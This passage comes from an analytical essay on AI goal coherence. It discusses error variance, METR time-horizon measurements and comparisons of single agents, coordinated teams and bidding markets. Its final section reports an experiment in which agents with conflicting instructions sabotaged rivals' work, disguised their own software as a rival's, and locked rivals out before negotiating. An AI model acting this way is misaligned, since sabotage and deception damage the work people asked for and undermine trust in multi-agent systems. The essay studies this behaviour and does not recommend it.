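Critics object that none of this measures incoherence of goals. Suppose a better model reduces bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 3. Its total error falls from 18 to 4, but the share from variance rises from 50% to 75%, so its error-incoherence increases even though bias and variance both fell. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes this objection and adds that a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that the small networks in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal.

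One author, replying to the critique, agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured, which was how consistent a model's errors are across attempts. Another defended the findings, arguing that a model whose errors vary is less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal every time. That would matter for safety, but variable errors don't show that the model contains conflicting drives. A person who adds up a long column of figures and gets a different wrong total each time isn't torn between goals. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent, which is a fair summary of their results.

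The findings of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who pooled many answers before fitting utilities. Hägele and colleagues measured the variation that pooling hides. A model can have consistent preferences on average and still be unreliable on a particular attempt, especially a long one.

### Working for longer

Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are improving rapidly at tasks relevant to AI research.

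If each hour of a task carries the same chance of a mistake that ruins the result, a model with a one-hour horizon, meaning it completes one-hour tasks half the time, has a 50% chance of such a mistake every hour. To complete a 27-hour task half the time, a model can have only about a 2.5% chance per hour, because 0.975²⁷ is roughly 0.5. A model whose horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours would have become much better at avoiding or correcting errors, even if variance still accounted for most of the remaining errors.

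ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change measured time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The estimated speed of improvement changed by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

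To complete a long task, a model must direct many actions at one result, which is a form of unity of choice. But the person who set the task chose the goal, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. A building firm can finish a house to a customer's plans even if its managers disagree about what the firm should do next year. Likewise, a model's success on long tasks doesn't show that it would make consistent trade-offs between goals of its own, or that one part of it is in charge.

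Models do worse when the target is vague. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This failure may reflect poor judgement rather than conflicting aims, but it means that the evidence for sustained, unified action comes mostly from tasks with a clear measure of success.

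### One agent, a hub or a group of peers

Researchers can compare command with bargaining more directly in groups of AI models, because they can change how a group is organised while keeping its members the same. But each member is a separate system with its own memory and instructions, so the members resemble the employees of a firm more than the drives of a mind.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools and matched amounts of computation. In one kind, a coordinator assigned work to the other agents and combined their results. In another, peers discussed the task until they reached a consensus. The table shows average success rates.

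| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Whether a task went to one agent or a team mattered more than whether the team had a coordinator or worked as peers. Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. Teams split these few steps between agents and used up their computation on messages. Across all tasks and team types, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

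Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, a given task may therefore need less division of labour, although people will also give the models harder tasks. Adding a coordinator did not reduce coordination overhead, which was 285% for teams with a coordinator and 263% for teams of peers. But the teams had at most four agents, and routing messages through a coordinator removes few links in such a small group.

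The peers in this experiment had no prices, so they were closer to a coalition than a market. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes a small trial with bidding. Three models bid for each of 15 tasks, and if the winner's answer was poor, another model could try. The trial compared this arrangement with one strong model working alone and with a hub that divided each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result.

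| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The market did best on reasoning problems, scoring 7.1 against 5.1 for the lone model and 5.2 for the hub. The lone model did best on programming, where it helps to keep the whole design in one memory. The market probably succeeded more because of second attempts than because of prices, since the models were poor at predicting which tasks they could do. The market also relied on a judge to score the answers, so it still involved some authority. With only 15 tasks, a few lucky answers could have changed the ranking.

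### Tools and peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when one can use another as a tool, sending a clear request and receiving a result. They struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game. Telling the agents to take assignments from a "CEO" made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement.

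Agents using two older models often made incompatible changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Agents using the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had fewer conflicts because they mostly kept to their own files and hardly worked together, as near-decomposability would suggest. Only agents using Sonnet 5, the most recent model in this test, both shared files extensively and got most of their changes accepted.

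Communication was difficult even when agents had no reason to cheat. In another experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while each agent had private facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups using other models in only 17–36%. The groups lost information through honest failures to share it or take it seriously, as team theory would predict when communication is difficult.

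Agents with incompatible instructions behaved much worse. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested sabotaged their rivals, and some disguised their own software as a rival's. This meets all four requirements for opportunism, though the conflict was between separate systems rather than parts of one mind.

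No arbiter settled these disputes, but 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Some of the more capable agents locked their rivals out before negotiating, so greater ability also made them better at using force. Capable agents can therefore sometimes settle a conflict without a superior, although the agents in each run were copies of one model and may have understood each other more easily than different models would.
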